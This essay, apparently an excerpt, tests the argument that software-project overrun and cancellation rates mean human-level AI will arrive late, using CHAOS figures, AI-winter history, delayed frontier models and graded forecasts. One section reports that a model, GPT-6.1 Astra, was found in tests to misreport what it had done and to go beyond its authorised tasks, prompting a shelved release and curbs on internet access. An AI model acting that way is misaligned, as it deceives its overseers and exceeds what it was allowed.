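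Finally, the forecaster should decide what belongs in a reference class before knowing the outcomes. *Multitudinous outside views* makes this point about the Covid-19 pandemic, where the best class for predicting how well the United States would respond became clear only afterwards. In 2019, an international index had ranked the country first for preparedness. Any list that starts from famous successes, such as Apollo and Davidson's 11 technologies, has the same problem, and so does any list of notorious software disasters.

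A better list would be one written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had a panel judge the forecasts, and it rated about 80% of those in computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. The list has enough cases and includes the failures, although Kahn and Wiener left out anything they thought unlikely. A forecaster who uses it for human-level AI still has to decide whether to start from the 80% for computing or the lower figure for other fields.

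## From a project's failure to a technology's delay

If the first five premises are true, any given project to build human-level AI will probably run late or collapse. But contrary to premise 6, it doesn't follow that the technology will come late or never.

### A plan and a date

The same percentage overrun adds more years to a longer estimate. The table applies three schedule overruns to a laboratory's ten-year plan and to the thirty-year forecast that Vinge made in 1993. The 25% overrun comes from the surveys of software projects, and the other two come from conflicting readings of the 1994 CHAOS result.

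| Schedule overrun | A ten-year plan takes | A thirty-year forecast takes | Vinge's 2023 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 years | 37.5 years | 2030 |
| 122% | 22 years | 67 years | about 2060 |
| 222% | 32 years | 97 years | about 2090 |

The correction makes sense for the plan, because the record shows how much other managers underestimated the time they needed. But Vinge based his date largely on the growth of computing power, and software managers' optimism is not evidence of how fast chips improve.

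Applying the percentage to a date also gives inconsistent answers. Suppose someone in 2013 repeated Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence by 2023, for the same reasons. A 25% overrun would move this ten-year forecast to 2025 and Vinge's thirty-year forecast to 2030. The corrected dates differ by five years only because Vinge made his prediction earlier. A project avoids this problem because its schedule starts when the work does.

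A forecaster could apply the overrun only to the programming, but would have to guess how much of the forecast was for programming. If twenty of Vinge's thirty years were for waiting for better computers and ten for writing the software, a 25% overrun would add two and a half years.

Forecast dates can also slip when there is no project to run late. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that in 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994. His date had moved back sixteen years in the space of eight, although nobody had started a $500 million project. Forecasts like this may well need correcting, but the relevant evidence is how earlier forecasts turned out rather than how often software projects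 fail.

### Five attempts and one missing idea

A technology can arrive if only one project succeeds. Take the 31% cancellation rate from the 1994 CHAOS report, and suppose that five organisations try to build human-level AI independently. The chance that all five cancel is

0.31⁵ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. Even at 43%, the failure rate for the largest projects in the 2015 edition, it would be only 1.5%. Extra attempts also reduce delay, because the technology arrives when the fastest team finishes. If each of five teams has an even chance of finishing within fifteen years, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will.

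These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that human-level AI requires an idea that none of the teams has, in which case they all fail. Otherwise, each has the same 31% chance of cancellation as before. The chance that all five fail is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31⁵ ≈ 0.302

or about 30%, a hundred times higher.

| Number of attempts | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 30% chance of a shared missing idea |
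|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 30% |

A forecaster can't use the cancellation rate to choose between the two columns. A single project fails 31% of the time in the independent case and 52% in the last column, but that gap disappears if projects rarely fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose they do so only 1.4% of the time, with the same 30% chance of a missing idea. A single project then also fails 31% of the time, and five projects still have a 30% chance of all failing. A 31% cancellation rate is therefore compatible with both a 0.3% chance and a 30% chance that nobody succeeds. The difference depends on whether the projects would fail for a shared reason, such as a missing idea, or for separate ones, such as a weak sponsor at one bank, which doesn't stop another bank from finishing its software. The CHAOS surveys didn't measure whether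 failures were shared in this way.

AI companies have failed for a shared reason before. In the 1980s many of them built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists such as doctors. One founder recalled that new companies seemed to appear every week, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. But Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) describes how the programs generally couldn't learn, were unreliable outside their narrow subjects and cost a lot to maintain. None of the four leading specialist firms it names still exists. Neural networks could learn, but the major AI textbooks of the time left them out or, in one case, dismissed them in two sentences.

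Researchers elsewhere, many of them in psychology and engineering, kept working on neural networks. In 2009 one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, began a summer project at Microsoft with two graduate students. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that within months they matched a speech recognition system the company had worked on for more than a decade. The project was short because researchers had already spent decades developing the method. Even if it had taken three times as long as planned, speech recognition would have improved only slightly later.

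AI research has recently become concentrated on one approach again. At a major AI conference, Senator counted one paper with large language models in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025. If these models lack something essential to human-level AI, many teams may get stuck at the same point. The count is a reason not to treat the current attempts as independent, though it doesn't show that anything is missing.

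### What failed projects leave behind

In 1969 Bell Labs withdrew from Multics, an ambitious operating system project with MIT and General Electric that was running late. The same year Ken Thompson, who had worked on Multics, began a much smaller system at Bell Labs. It became Unix, which borrowed some of Multics's ideas and whose descendants and imitators now run most of the world's servers and phones. Bell Labs's withdrawal did not mean that shared, general-purpose operating systems were far off, since Unix had become one within a few years.

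Speech recognition took much longer. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran computing research at the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA), started a programme to make computers understand continuous speech. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers recommended 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to follow the programme with another five-year project. One of the systems at least came close to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test it, and some of the agency's managers thought the programme had failed. The agency ended the programme without funding the second project.

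James and Janet Baker had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the programme's main contractors. They calculated which words were likely to follow each other, while most other researchers tried to give the computer rules of English and knowledge about the speaker. The Bakers took their method to IBM, then to a subsidiary of Exxon, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In July 1997 Dragon released a program with a 23,000-word vocabulary that could transcribe continuous speech, and IBM released a rival the next month.

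This case gives some support to both sides. The cancelled programme led to a successful product, but the product appeared 26 years after the programme began. If Roberts expected such a system within the ten years he had in mind, the technology overran its schedule by 160%, far above the 25% average for software projects.

Dragon got through those years partly by selling weaker versions. Its 1990 dictation program required users to pause between words, which limited its market, but some disabled people found it useful. Custom projects and government research contracts also brought in money. Challenged software projects also end with a working system, and AI developers can sell weaker models while they work on better ones.

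A partly delivered project brings a technology closer only if the next version can build on it. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to configure orders. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Database companies later built rule-processing features into their own products, so the work wasn't wasted. But writing more rules for configuring computer orders didn't lead to human-level AI.

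### When the money runs out

The best defence of premise 6 is that repeated failures can use up the money for a whole field. The attempts would then not be independent, because investors who lose faith in one AI company may lose faith in its competitors too. Vinge described an extreme version in 2007, in which failed software projects reduce the demand for better chips until computers stop improving. AI funding did fall after earlier disappointments, so we can partly test this defence against history.

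Historians disagree about whether there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Technology's Stories reports that ARPA began cutting AI funding at the start of the decade, after researchers made promises they couldn't keep. Some areas certainly suffered. American funding for machine translation dried up after a critical report in 1966, and IBM didn't extend its successful statistical methods to translation until the late 1980s. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill helped persuade the government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. But *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that the research council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory.

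During the Vietnam War, Congress also restricted the military to research with a direct military use. This rule could have hurt AI research even if every project had succeeded, but the National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for the three main university laboratories didn't fall much. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership measures interest rather than money, but such rapid growth suggests that the field as a whole didn't collapse. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher whose history Muehlhauser quotes, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

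The collapse of the late 1980s is much better evidence for the reply. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined a worst case in which the American military's autonomous vehicles, Japan's Fifth Generation project and every startup failed, and nobody could get money for AI. Much of this happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems shrank. Communications of the ACM reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer opportunities for graduate students and young researchers.

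Nobody knows how much this delayed AI. As a rough illustration, if the amount of AI research fell steadily to half its 1986 level by 1999, then rose steadily back to that level by 2012, the average shortfall over those 26 years would be 25%. The field would have lost about six and a half years' worth of work at the 1986 rate. The halving is invented, and the loss would be larger if research would otherwise have grown.

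The loss would be smaller if the missing money would mostly have gone to more expert systems. Much of the work that later mattered continued under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984 and kept funding it into the late 1990s. By 1996 banks could buy machines that used neural networks to read cheques. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the loss of faith in the old methods also made room for new ones. A delay of several years is plausible, but the 1980s collapse didn't end the field.

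Contrary to Vinge's scenario, computers also kept improving, and AI researchers benefited from better hardware whose development other customers had paid for. The companies that made specialised machines for expert systems lost their market to general-purpose computers, which had far more customers and cost much less. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network that ran on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed mainly for video games.

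That protection may be weaker now. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. The specialised AI machines of the 1980s sold in small numbers, mostly to research laboratories. AI chips are now a major business for some of the world's most valuable companies, so a collapse in AI spending would hit chipmakers directly, as Vinge's scenario requires.

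Ordinary software failures could contribute to such a collapse. One hospital giving up on installing an AI system would barely affect the date of human-level AI, but thousands of customers giving up would leave developers with less money for research. Something similar happened to expert systems, when companies that had bought them to replace human experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital Equipment Corporation employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems.

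Senator cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' pilot projects with generative AI fail. The figure depends heavily on what counts as failure, and a failed pilot costs an AI developer little if the customer keeps paying for other uses. A forecaster who wanted to predict a delay from these failures would have to estimate how many customers would stop paying and how much of the developers' research depends on that revenue.

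## How AI plans and forecasts have turned out

If AI projects behave like other software projects, developers should often miss their own deadlines and abandon some of what they start. Enough of their dates are now public for a rough check. People in this debate also cite researchers' forecasts and the experience of companies that install AI, but those are evidence about predicting and using AI, not about whether developers finish their projects on time or at all.

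### Developers' plans

The table lists six plans. The dates for Orion, Behemoth and GPT-6.1 Astra come from press reports about the companies' schedules, and the developers announced the others.

| Project | Planned date | Actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCog, human-level AI | 2019–2021 | – | not delivered |
| OpenAI's "Orion" | mid-2024 | February 2025 | released late, as GPT-4.5 |
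| Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025, then June | – | never released |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | June 2026 | – | shelved |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | September 2026 | September 2026 | reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | – | shelved; GPT-6.2 followed in November |

OpenCog is the only one of these that set out to build human-level AI. Its roadmap listed a series of developmental stages ending in "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–2021. By 2019 the project had a vision program that could recognise handwritten digits, a learning program that evolved small programs to fit data, a rule-based language parser and a shared store of knowledge meant to connect them. The vision and learning programs never ran on hardware powerful enough for more than toy problems. The knowledge store scaled badly, the developers never joined the parts into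 one working system, and investors lost interest.

Late integration is a well-known cause of software failure, so OpenCog supports the argument to some extent. But better project management probably wouldn't have saved OpenCog or Cyc, because nobody knew whether the design would work. OpenCog's failure also didn't delay anyone else. Large companies got speech recognition and translation working with neural networks during the same decade. One OpenCog developer gave a looser estimate of no more than about twenty years with enough money, and that period doesn't end until about 2031.

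Orion looks more like an ordinary overrun. The Wall Street Journal (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported that OpenAI had been working on the model for more than 18 months and that its partner Microsoft had expected to see it around mid-2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and each time the model fell short of researchers' hopes. The company released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and kept the name GPT-5 for a different system, which came out that August.

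If work on Orion began between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and June 2023, the planned development time was 12 to 15 months. Orion was released about eight months late, an overrun of 53% to 67%. That is more than twice the 25% average overrun for software projects. However, the start date is a guess, and the planned release date is based on Microsoft's expectation, which may not have matched OpenAI's plan.

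In April 2025, Meta previewed Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had moved its internal release target from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released Behemoth, but it had already used the model to help train Maverick, a smaller one that it did release.

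Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), the model wasn't good enough at programming. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, but the model improved less than expected, so Google restarted training. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) reported that in August the analysis firm SemiAnalysis thought Google might have shelved the model and might promote its Gemini 4 series early to fill the gap. Google announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September.

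Google's and Meta's models came out of training worse than the companies wanted, which can happen even if the loss falls exactly as predicted. Nothing in these reports suggests that the training code failed to run. Retraining takes time and money, so it counts as an overrun. But OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while Google was retraining, so the delay hurt Google much more than it delayed the technology.

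### A model that worked too freely

GPT-6.1 Astra had a different problem. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

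It isn't obvious how to score this release. Rai's headline describes it as shelved, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as only delayed. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier version as scrapped. A survey in the style of the CHAOS reports could count one cancelled project and one successful one, or a single project that finished a few weeks late. Either way, customers who were waiting for a better Astra got one within seven weeks of the end of September.

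The cause matters more for the forecast. An ordinary program that fails its acceptance tests usually does less than it should, whereas GPT-6.1 did things nobody had asked for. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems that autumn, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Delays like these could become longer as models become more capable, and their length can't be estimated from payroll and booking projects, which had no comparable delays.

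GPT-6.2 then sold badly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. A shortfall like this could eventually slow research at OpenAI, but investors were still funding AI. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering ever.

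### The research intern

OpenAI met one of its deadlines. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that it might fail completely at these goals. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

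This is the most relevant success in the table, because the goal was an ability rather than a product name, and OpenAI set the date eleven months ahead. But the original goal was loose, and OpenAI supplied the definition, the measurements and the verdict. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A manager might or might not find that acceptable from a human intern.

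Of the five company projects, one was on time, one was late and three never came out. This sample is too selective to support a general cancellation rate of 60%. These cases are well known because something newsworthy happened to them, and they leave out dozens of models that came out without trouble, as well as training runs that companies abandoned without telling anyone. Companies announce their successes but have little reason to publicise a cancellation unless they have already promised the model. Many models first become public on the day of their release, so outsiders have no estimate to compare with the result.

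### Early researchers' forecasts

People who argue that AI always arrives late usually cite its founders' optimistic predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction, an overrun of 300%. In 1967 another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

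Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that people often exaggerate this record. The most extreme quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in Life magazine. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

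A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence.

| Answer | Share | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | 1992 |
| In 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| In more than 50 years | 42% | none |

About 59% of these forecasts were therefore too optimistic, but those in the largest group have not yet been proved wrong. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier mistakes. John McCarthy, who had reportedly hoped in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, said in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years. A small number of people made the notorious forecasts over about seventeen years. Most early papers on AI gave no date, and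 people who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one.

The critic who most impressed Muehlhauser in hindsight was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus took the inside view, arguing from the details of what 1960s programs did and how people think, rather than from how often software projects failed. His criticism applied to hand-written systems.

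### Recent forecasts

More recent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be slower than it was. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after three years instead of the eight the median expert had expected, or 62% less time.

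Forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark, a programming test called SWE-bench Verified. Survey respondents expected the best score to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The same respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. An AI can win a gold medal in mathematics without being human-level, so people can underestimate progress on tests and still expect human-level AI too early.

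AI companies and their owners have tended to forecast advances too early. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marked as mostly false. Anthropic has forecast that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. The strategic bias that Flyvbjerg described may partly explain these early forecasts.

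The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest graded list of predictions. It makes about ten each year for the next twelve months. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting a partial hit as half, its predictions did best on products and company behaviour (75%) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38%). The report found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this prediction wrong a year later, but someone did spend that much afterwards.

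The authors grade themselves, but they publish the reason for each verdict, so readers can check the grades. A technology that takes two years to arrive instead of the forecast one has overrun by 100%, but a one-year delay is hardly what people mean when they argue that human-level AI will be late.

### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027. The scenario contains many numerical predictions with dates, so the group could later compare its pace with actual progress. In February 2026 the group estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August its preferred estimate was "About 75% speed", with a range of 70% to 90%, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

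If *p* is the pace, everything takes 1/*p* times as long, so the schedule overrun is

1/*p* − 1

At a pace of 65%, events take 54% longer (1/0.65 − 1). The table also applies each pace to an event that the scenario placed 24 months ahead.

| Grading | Pace | Schedule overrun | 24 months become |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, main estimate | 65% | 54% | 37 months |
| February, median of single predictions | 84% | 19% | 29 months |
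| August, low end | 70% | 43% | 34 months |
| August, preferred figure | 75% | 33% | 32 months |
| August, high end | 90% | 11% | 27 months |

The two February figures use the same fifteen predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so counting each prediction equally gives a faster pace than averaging by category. Other results varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 percentage points by mid-2025, compared with 13 in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

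The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't prove that progress sped up, either. In August the group stopped grading some expired predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, on which the scenario had done badly. That was reasonable, but it makes the two figures hard to compare, much as changing definitions did in the CHAOS reports.

An overrun of 33% to 54% is fairly close to the 25% average for software projects, and adding a software-style delay to *AI 2027* would have made its forecast more accurate. But *AI 2027* is a set of outsiders' guesses about a fictional company rather than a project plan. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, even though any particular detailed story is unlikely.

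*AI 2027* depicted a superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but Lifland's own median forecast was 2030, at least 57 months after. His forecast implied progress at 40% or less of the scenario's pace. If progress continues at 65% or 75% of that pace, the superhuman programmer will arrive between the two dates, both of which came from the same small group. The group's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for pauses like OpenAI's.

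### Companies that install AI

Two much-quoted figures put the failure rate of AI projects at 80% and 95%. Both concern organisations trying to use AI.

People usually attribute the 80% failure rate for AI projects to RAND. Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry (2024) wrote in RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* that by some estimates more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. They were repeating other people's estimates. For their own research, they interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which is a reasonable way to look for causes but can't produce a rate. The comparison also implies that about 40% of ordinary IT projects fail, well above the 5% to 20% that organisations seem to cancel, so "fail" must cover much more than cancellation.

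Most of the causes they found could apply to any software project. Managers misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem, lacked the right data or infrastructure, or cared more about using the latest technology than about solving the problem. Only one cause, choosing problems too difficult for AI, has much to do with the limits of the technology.

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. The study covered both specialised tools and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. It counted a specialised tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

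| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which never piloted a specialised tool, although people often quote the result as "95% of pilots fail". Of the organisations that did pilot a specialised tool, 5 out of 20 (25%) succeeded. For general chatbots, it was 40 out of 50 (80%). The study encouraged the confusion by describing its headline result in terms of both organisations and pilots.

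As with "189%", the meaning of this memorable number depends on what it is a percentage of. The sample also has a familiar weakness, since managers who answer surveys at conferences aren't randomly selected. Like the Standish Group, NANDA had an interest in its conclusion, because it develops technology for connecting AI agents and the study recommended more systems of that kind. But it was more open than Standish about its methods, so outsiders can recalculate the percentage.

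*The state of AI in 2026*, a larger survey by McKinsey, found that 37% of firms reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Even if every other firm counts as a failure, the failure rate is 63% rather than 95%. Meanwhile, the share of large firms expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40%. Firms were evidently willing to use more AI before they saw an effect on their profits.

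In all these cases the model already existed when the project began, so a failed pilot can't have delayed its invention. The results do provide some evidence about what the models lack, because Challapally and colleagues blamed many of the failures on tools that didn't remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works. A new employee does both within weeks, so a system that can't is probably still short of human level. Fixing that is a research problem, and the number of abandoned pilots doesn't show how long it will take.
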